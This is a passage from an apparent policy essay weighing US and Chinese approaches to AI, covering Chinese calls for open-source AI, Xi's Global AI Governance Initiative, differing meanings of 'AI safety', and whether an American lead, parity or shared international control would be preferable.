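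Forum comments are not a representative sample of opinion, and Chinese writers cannot criticise their own government as freely as they criticise Anthropic. Liu, for example, cut short his description of communism because he feared the censors would block it.

His remedy is to make the most advanced AI open and cheap. This gives people some independence, since no government or company can take back a model they have downloaded. But nobody can recall a model that turns out to help terrorists make a weapon, either. People would also have to rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing their best models, and some have already stopped. Other Chinese writers similarly contrast American monopoly with Chinese openness. Marianne Lu analyses one such article, from the journal *Beijing Cultural Review*, in the ChinAI issue *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* In the same issue, Ding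 calls some of the article's comparisons overly crude.

### China's proposals for governing AI

China's government presents itself as the defender of countries that an American lead would leave out. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and supports a role for the United Nations. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping poorer countries build up their AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

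These proposals give other governments more of a voice than the American programmes do, but offer much less to the people those governments rule. Equal rights for countries "whatever their social system" would protect governments, including China's, that use AI to watch their critics. The proposals also give other countries no way to stop a Chinese laboratory from building something dangerous. Beijing has good reason to favour broad principles while it is behind, since rules against monopolies and export restrictions would mainly bind the United States.

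Chinese officials may also mean something different by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the Communist Party counts threats to its rule as threats to security. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, urges caution about the growing Western belief that China shares Western concerns about AI safety. As an example of "imagined convergence", it cites a pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. The US and China could therefore strike a bargain to keep AI safe and disagree about what they had promised.

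### Better than which alternative?

Advocates can accept most of these objections and still argue that an imperfect democratic lead is better than the likely alternative. That argument is convincing if the alternative is an unchallenged Chinese Communist Party. American presidents must leave office after two terms, and courts sometimes rule against them. China abolished its president's term limit in 2018, and its courts answer to the Party.

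But China has only a fraction of the American computing power, so losing the lead would more likely leave the two countries roughly level, at least at first. Parity would have advantages for other countries, which could choose between suppliers and could not easily be dictated to by either power. It would also have dangers, because both governments could misuse AI and neither could slow down alone without falling behind. Amodei thinks parity would favour China, while Ding doubts that China would put equally good models to better use. People who make the democratic case rarely compare their preferred outcome with parity in any detail. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes many conversations in which people around the AI industry said they were not China experts and then defended a strategy that depends on what China will do.

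A lead might also do little to prevent permanent repression inside China, the danger that gives Amodei's case much of its moral force. Chinese police could use AI to read people's messages without having the world's best model. If China were 24 months behind at the end of 2028, it would have models as good as the best American ones of late 2026. A shortage of chips could limit how many people the government watched and how much surveillance technology China exported. An American lead would therefore do more to protect Taiwan or Japan from Chinese coercion than to protect Chinese citizens from their own government.

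Shared international control would have broader consent than any national lead. Advocates of a US lead usually dismiss it as unrealistic, and the failure of the Baruch Plan gives them some support. But the United States is one of the governments that now reject shared control, so its own policy is one of the obstacles to agreement.

A temporary lead would be easier to justify than a permanent one. In September Amodei wrote that his measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). If the United States used those years to pass laws against AI surveillance and to give its allies a vote, other countries might reasonably tolerate the lead. They would still need some way to make Washington share power when the time was up. The Roman Republic limited emergency dictators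 to six months in office, and that limit held for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar, backed by loyal armies, ignored it.
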